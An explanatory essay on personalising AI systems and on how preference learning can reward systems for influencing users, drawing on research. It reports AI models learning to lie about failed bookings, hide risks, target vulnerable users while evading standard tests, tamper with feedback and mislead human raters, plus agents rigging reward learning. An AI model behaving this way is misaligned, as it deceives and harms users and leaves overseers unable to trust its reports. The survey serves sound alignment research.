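Even a fair sample of answers to a good question can mislead a developer who pools answers from people with different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a user with average tastes would choose a reply with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. A model trained on the pooled votes would learn to add tables for everyone, although 42% of users prefer replies without them. Pooling does less harm when most people agree. For example, only 9% prefer shorter replies.

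To measure what users lose from pooling, the researchers collected replies from ten models to 4,916 prompts. They simulated users with tastes drawn from their estimated distribution and compared several methods of routing, or choosing which model's reply each user gets. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user in their data.

| What the system knows | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
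|---|---|
| The prompt and all ten replies | 54% |
| The user's tastes, with one model for all of that user's prompts | 55% |
| The prompt, all ten replies, and tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| The prompt, all ten replies, and the user's exact tastes | 65% |

Knowing the user raised the system's win rate from 54% to 65%. Much of that gain is possible with a single model, because its replies to the same prompt also vary. When the system knew the user's exact tastes and chose among ten replies from Gemini alone, it won 61% of the time.

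All of these are predictions. No person voted on the system's choices, and the same formula generated the simulated users and scored the results. The more serious uncertainty is whether tastes last. Arena links few votes to the same person, so the researchers couldn't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste. If much of the variation comes from such changes, a system that learns someone's tastes from past choices will gain less than the table's predictions.

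Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, found even larger differences between types of user when language models judged answers to programming problems. The judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, and preferred one of them in 3% of cases when judging as a beginner and in 91% when judging as an advanced user. When the researchers also rewrote the problems to suit each user, the figures were 77% and 58%, so the wording of the request mattered as much as the person judging the answers. These results may exaggerate how much real users differ, since a language model told to judge as a beginner may apply a stereotype. Two of the three judges were also the models being compared.

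The usual correction is to start with the average and adjust it for each person as they answer. Suppose a new user sees five pairs of replies that differ only in whether they have a table, and always picks the one without. Based on Fradkin and colleagues' estimates of how much people vary, the system should lower the predicted chance that this user will choose the reply with a table, from 54% to about 31%. The prediction shouldn't fall to zero, because someone with no strong view could easily have given the same five answers. Real replies differ in many ways at once, so learning takes longer. In the simulation, ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and knowing the user's preferences exactly, and 40 comparisons closed 58%.

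Learning each person's preferences separately can also save money. In a simulation with three users, *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) found that a separate learner for each user chose models at a lower cost than one that pooled their answers. Both approaches kept satisfaction above the required level, so the result is evidence of savings but not of greater satisfaction.

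A system can also describe the user's tastes to a single model in plain words. Fradkin and colleagues predict that Gemini's replies with such instructions would beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time if the user's tastes were known exactly. But links account for 42% of the gain, and a link raises a reply's score in the formula whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate would be 61%. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned a simpler remedy, letting people choose among several default personalities. Choosing takes almost no effort, but people may pick the personality that flatters them most.

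Pooling people's answers harms one-time calibration as much as it harms a loop, because pooling is a decision about how to use the answers. One-time calibration can also correct the problem if the system asks each person a few questions at the start and keeps their answers separate. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, the first ten comparisons produced half the improvement that all 40 did, so even a short first session would be worthwhile. Whether to keep asking after that depends on whether the person's tastes stay the same from one task to the next.

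## Can a system influence the preferences it learns?

A system that is learning a person's tastes may also change them. Suppose a household robot cooks excellent pasta but mediocre curry for Ana, who prefers curry. Its training rewards it for dinners that satisfy the preferences in its records. The robot can increase its reward by learning to cook better curry, or by making it more likely that pasta is recorded as Ana's preference.

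The system could change Ana's answer. If it asks, "You'd be happy with pasta again, wouldn't you?", she may politely agree while still wanting curry. It could change Ana herself by serving pasta every night until she likes it better. Or it could choose whom or what to ask, by asking her son, who always says pasta, or by offering Ana only pasta or plain rice. The records look much the same in all three cases, but only in the second does Ana enjoy the pasta more than she would have enjoyed the curry.

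The robot doesn't have to plan any of this. If leading questions happen to precede high scores, training makes leading questions more frequent.

### Asking the parent with the easier answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem mathematically. Its main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is easier in banking, so the child can earn 10 points if the goal is to become a banker but only 1 if it is to become a doctor.

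In their formal setting, an agent takes a series of actions and observes something after each one. The complete record is a history, *h*. A reward function, *R*, gives every history a score, and the learning process turns each history into probabilities for the possible reward functions. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

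The policy affects the history, and the history determines both what the agent has achieved and which reward function judges it.

If a parent says "banker" with probability *p*, asking that parent is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. If the mother says "banker" 90% of the time and the father 20% of the time, asking her is worth 9.1 and asking him is worth 2.8, so the child asks the mother. The child would give up to 6.3 points to ask her rather than the father, although nothing in the example makes her advice better.

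Armstrong and colleagues use an extreme case in which the mother always says "banker", the father always says "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child a point. The child still asks her, because doing so gives a score of 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Judged by either goal alone, the child would have scored one point more by asking the father. The learning process makes it worthwhile to accept this certain loss so as to be judged by the easier goal.

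An agent may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a small world with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. Both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither remained undecided between the two careers. It went straight for the money, which it calculated was worth 4.9 points. Under the goal that both parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, while an agent that went for the stethoscope scored 0.9.

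### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. It is *unriggable* if this average stays the same whatever the agent does, from any point onward. *Uninfluenceable* is a stricter condition, under which the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about those facts:

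$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here μ stands for a possible world, such as one in which both parents favour medicine. What the parents would say decides which kind of process the child has:

| What the parents would say | Can the child shift the average goal? | Can the child's choice of parent ever decide the goal? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always "banker", father always "doctor" | Yes | Yes | Riggable |
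| Each says either with 50% probability, independently | No | Yes, when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both always agree, with 50% probability for each career | No | No | Uninfluenceable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a system can't expect evidence about a fixed fact to move its belief in a direction it chooses. For example, the coffee robot starts with a 50% belief that the person cares more about speed. Asking would move that belief to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability, so the average stays at 50%.

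This protection depends on a correct model of how people answer. Suppose the robot asks a leading question that people who care about speed agree with 95% of the time, and people who care about distance 50% of the time. If the robot still assumes the original 90% and 10%, its confidence that the person cares about speed will rise from 50% to 68% on average, so it can push its own estimate toward speed by asking leading questions. If it knows the true figures, a "yes" raises its confidence only to about 66%, a "no" lowers it to about 9%, and the average stays at 50%.

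Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function for every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The same behaviour is therefore best under both processes.

But that behaviour can still be bad. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, which makes the process unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process would also lead it to lose on purpose. The conditions therefore don't guarantee that the agent learns the goal its designers wanted.

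### Fixing the preferences in advance

One-time calibration removes the incentive to rig the answers. If Ana answers every question before the robot starts cooking, and the developer then freezes the reward function, nothing the robot does can change her recorded answers.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent is told instead to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. In a third version, the agent is told to pursue the goal that people would have written if they had never switched it on. It can still write in the envelope, but gains nothing by doing so. Using this third version makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent has to work out what would have happened without it.

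When developers fix preferences in advance, people can't correct them later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want to avoid rigging have to decide a great deal before it starts. They would also lose the benefits of collecting new answers as the policy changes.

Even a fixed reward function can reward a system for influencing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves only his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

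It can also lock people into a state they might otherwise leave. In another example, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist if the system shows him conspiracy videos. If he is already one when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the videos and try to bring him back if he loses interest. Asking him periodically may not help, because he may repeat that he wants them.

But a system that follows Bob's preferences from moment to moment has an incentive to convert him. In the example, the system loses 100 points for the first video because Bob doesn't want it, then gains 100 points for each later one because he now does. Converting him therefore produces a net gain from the third step onward.

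### Language models trained to win approval

These examples are invented, and real training may not produce such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

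In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

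Lying about the booking changed the rating without changing what the user wanted. Leaving out the risks changed what the user did and how they felt afterwards. The experiment didn't test whether a model would choose whom to ask, because the model had no control over who rated it.

Only some people would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy-like conversations in which 2% of users were vulnerable to it. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, but treated everyone else normally. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem.

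Adding safety data to the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when the feedback rewards it. It can't show how often real feedback rewards manipulation, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they describe the risky-advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if a small minority of real users would reward such behaviour.

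Some evidence suggests that AI systems can influence real people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive, though the evidence on whether personalisation helps is mixed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. This short-term change in beliefs does not establish a lasting change in what people want.

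After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI suspected that preference training contributes to sycophancy, but researchers disagree about how much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved training stage of several openly documented models and concludes that it arises mainly before preference training, when models learn from general text and example replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies.

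A model can have a habit of agreeing with mistaken users before it is trained on preferences, and that training can strengthen the habit. Suppose the model starts out agreeing with mistaken users in 20% of its replies, but in 35% of the replies that score best. Training will then make the agreement more common. Better preference data could prevent the increase but wouldn't remove the original 20%.

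### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Developers can also influence answers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm uses to interpret them. They wanted to change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself.

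Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. It lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one three-move clip shows the vehicle driving away from the goal and collecting two coins, for a total of −1, and another shows it driving straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. An algorithm based on the assumption that people compare the points earned within each clip predicts that they will choose the first. If the algorithm is instead based on the assumption that people judge how close each clip comes to the best possible play, it predicts that they will choose the second, because the vehicle in the first clip ends six moves further from the goal.

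The researchers tried three ways to influence people:

| Method | People per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's points, or its distance from best play | 39–43 | Answers moved significantly towards whichever measure people saw |
| Teach people to use one of the measures | 10 | Both measures worked in the same game, but only points worked in a new game |
| Reword the question | 9 | Only the wording for points had a significant effect |

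The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards judging paths by points, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle would probably end up. It instead moved answers significantly towards judging paths by the quality of the decisions, so a change of wording can have an effect the designer didn't intend.

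This kind of instruction helps when people would otherwise interpret a question differently from how the algorithm treats their answers. If Ana thinks the robot is asking what she wants tonight, but it records her answer as what she wants every night, a clearer question makes her answer more accurate.

Teaching people how to judge a system's behavior distorts their answers when the instruction excludes something they care about. If a developer teaches people to judge a robot's routes only by how much time they save, the answers will become very consistent, but they will no longer show that people dislike having the robot pass close to them.

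Agreement with the formula is a poor test of whether the instruction helped. People who learned to judge by points gave answers that fitted the points formula better, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse play than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to work out the underlying rewards from totals alone. They could detect the problem because they had taught everyone the true scores. When people judge by their own taste, a developer would have to check whether those people like the resulting behaviour.

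### Can designers remove the incentive?

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose that an agent choose one action to take and, independently, another to ask about. The agent learns only from the rating of the action it asked about.

Suppose a user rates honest replies 2 and flattering ones 1, but flattery puts her in a good mood that adds 5 to any rating. Ordinary training records 2 for honesty and 6 for flattery. With the separate question, if she gets each reply half the time, the average rating is 4.5 for honesty and 3.5 for flattery. Her mood raises both averages by 2.5, so the true difference of one point remains.

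In a simulated 3D game, an ordinary agent tampered with the blocks that stored its feedback in 78% of episodes. Agents that learned from approval of single actions, without looking ahead, tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the algorithm. Separating the questions from the actions reduced these rates to 6% and 12%. An agent with nothing to gain from tampering still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the method that reached 6% removed essentially all the deliberate tampering.

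The guarantee holds only if the influence shifts every answer equally. If flattery makes the user like flattery more, and so adds 5 only to her ratings of flattering replies, the averages become 2 for honesty and 3.5 for flattery. The method can correct for a good mood, but not for a change in what the person likes. It also requires people to judge an action's long-term consequences when they rate it. In the experiments, a program trained on the true rewards made these judgments instead.

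A developer can also use held-out raters, who judge the system's replies without ever having talked to it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about these raters, so it can't target one person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then recruited 45 people to judge whether the results were correct. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but barely improved the models' accuracy. In one version of the reading task, the raters' error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

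The reward was fixed before this training began, so one-time calibration wouldn't have prevented the problem. More time would probably have helped the raters, who had only three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, but it can't help a stranger judge whether Ana prefers curry.

A developer can ask people later whether they are glad of how the system influenced them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes this a formal requirement called reflective endorsement. Looking back, the person should not think a readily available alternative would have been better.

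One objection to relying on a person's later judgment is that the system may have influenced it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, she may end up content with her fast food and approve of everything it did. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far a system may change someone's preferences and to avoid conflict between short-term wishes and long-term values. They offer a mathematical sketch but no experiment, and someone would still have to measure how preferences change and decide how much change is too much.

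### Which changes are legitimate?

When Alice later orders fast food, the assistant has to decide which of her preferences to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a serious problem with each. These five show the main trade-offs:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections don't count |
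| Those she had at the start | She can't change her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them |
| All of them, so that no version of her is worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues, who propose the last rule, acknowledge that it can be too cautious. Kanwal and Tran think that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They think influence isn't bad in itself and can't be avoided, because asking about a preference already helps to form it. If the tourist discovers after ten questions about Italy that she minds long train journeys, she has learned something useful. Carroll and colleagues agree that people sometimes want a system to change them, for example in education or therapy.

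Even so, not every change is acceptable. The tourist's answers might look the same if the planner earned a commission on flights and had shown her only the slowest trains. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into the user's preferences. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure as well as an existing preference.

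*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that developers need to know what caused a change before they can decide how to treat it. If someone's moral judgements shift because they have thought the question through, the system should follow the later ones. If the shift comes from something the person would reject, it may be better to ignore it. Developers can't decide this from the scores alone. If the conspiracy videos in Bob's example were instead piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the scores could be identical, but many people would approve of the influence.

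A developer can at least find out whether the system is causing the change. They could randomly give some people a version that keeps asking but doesn't adapt to their answers, then ask everyone the same neutral questions a few months later. If 60% of people with the adaptive robot now prefer pasta, compared with 40% of the others, adaptation has probably changed their preferences, or at least their answers. The developer could also ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they want, to judge whether the change was welcome. Ana might want the robot to introduce her to new dishes, but not to talk her out of curry because it cooks curry badly.
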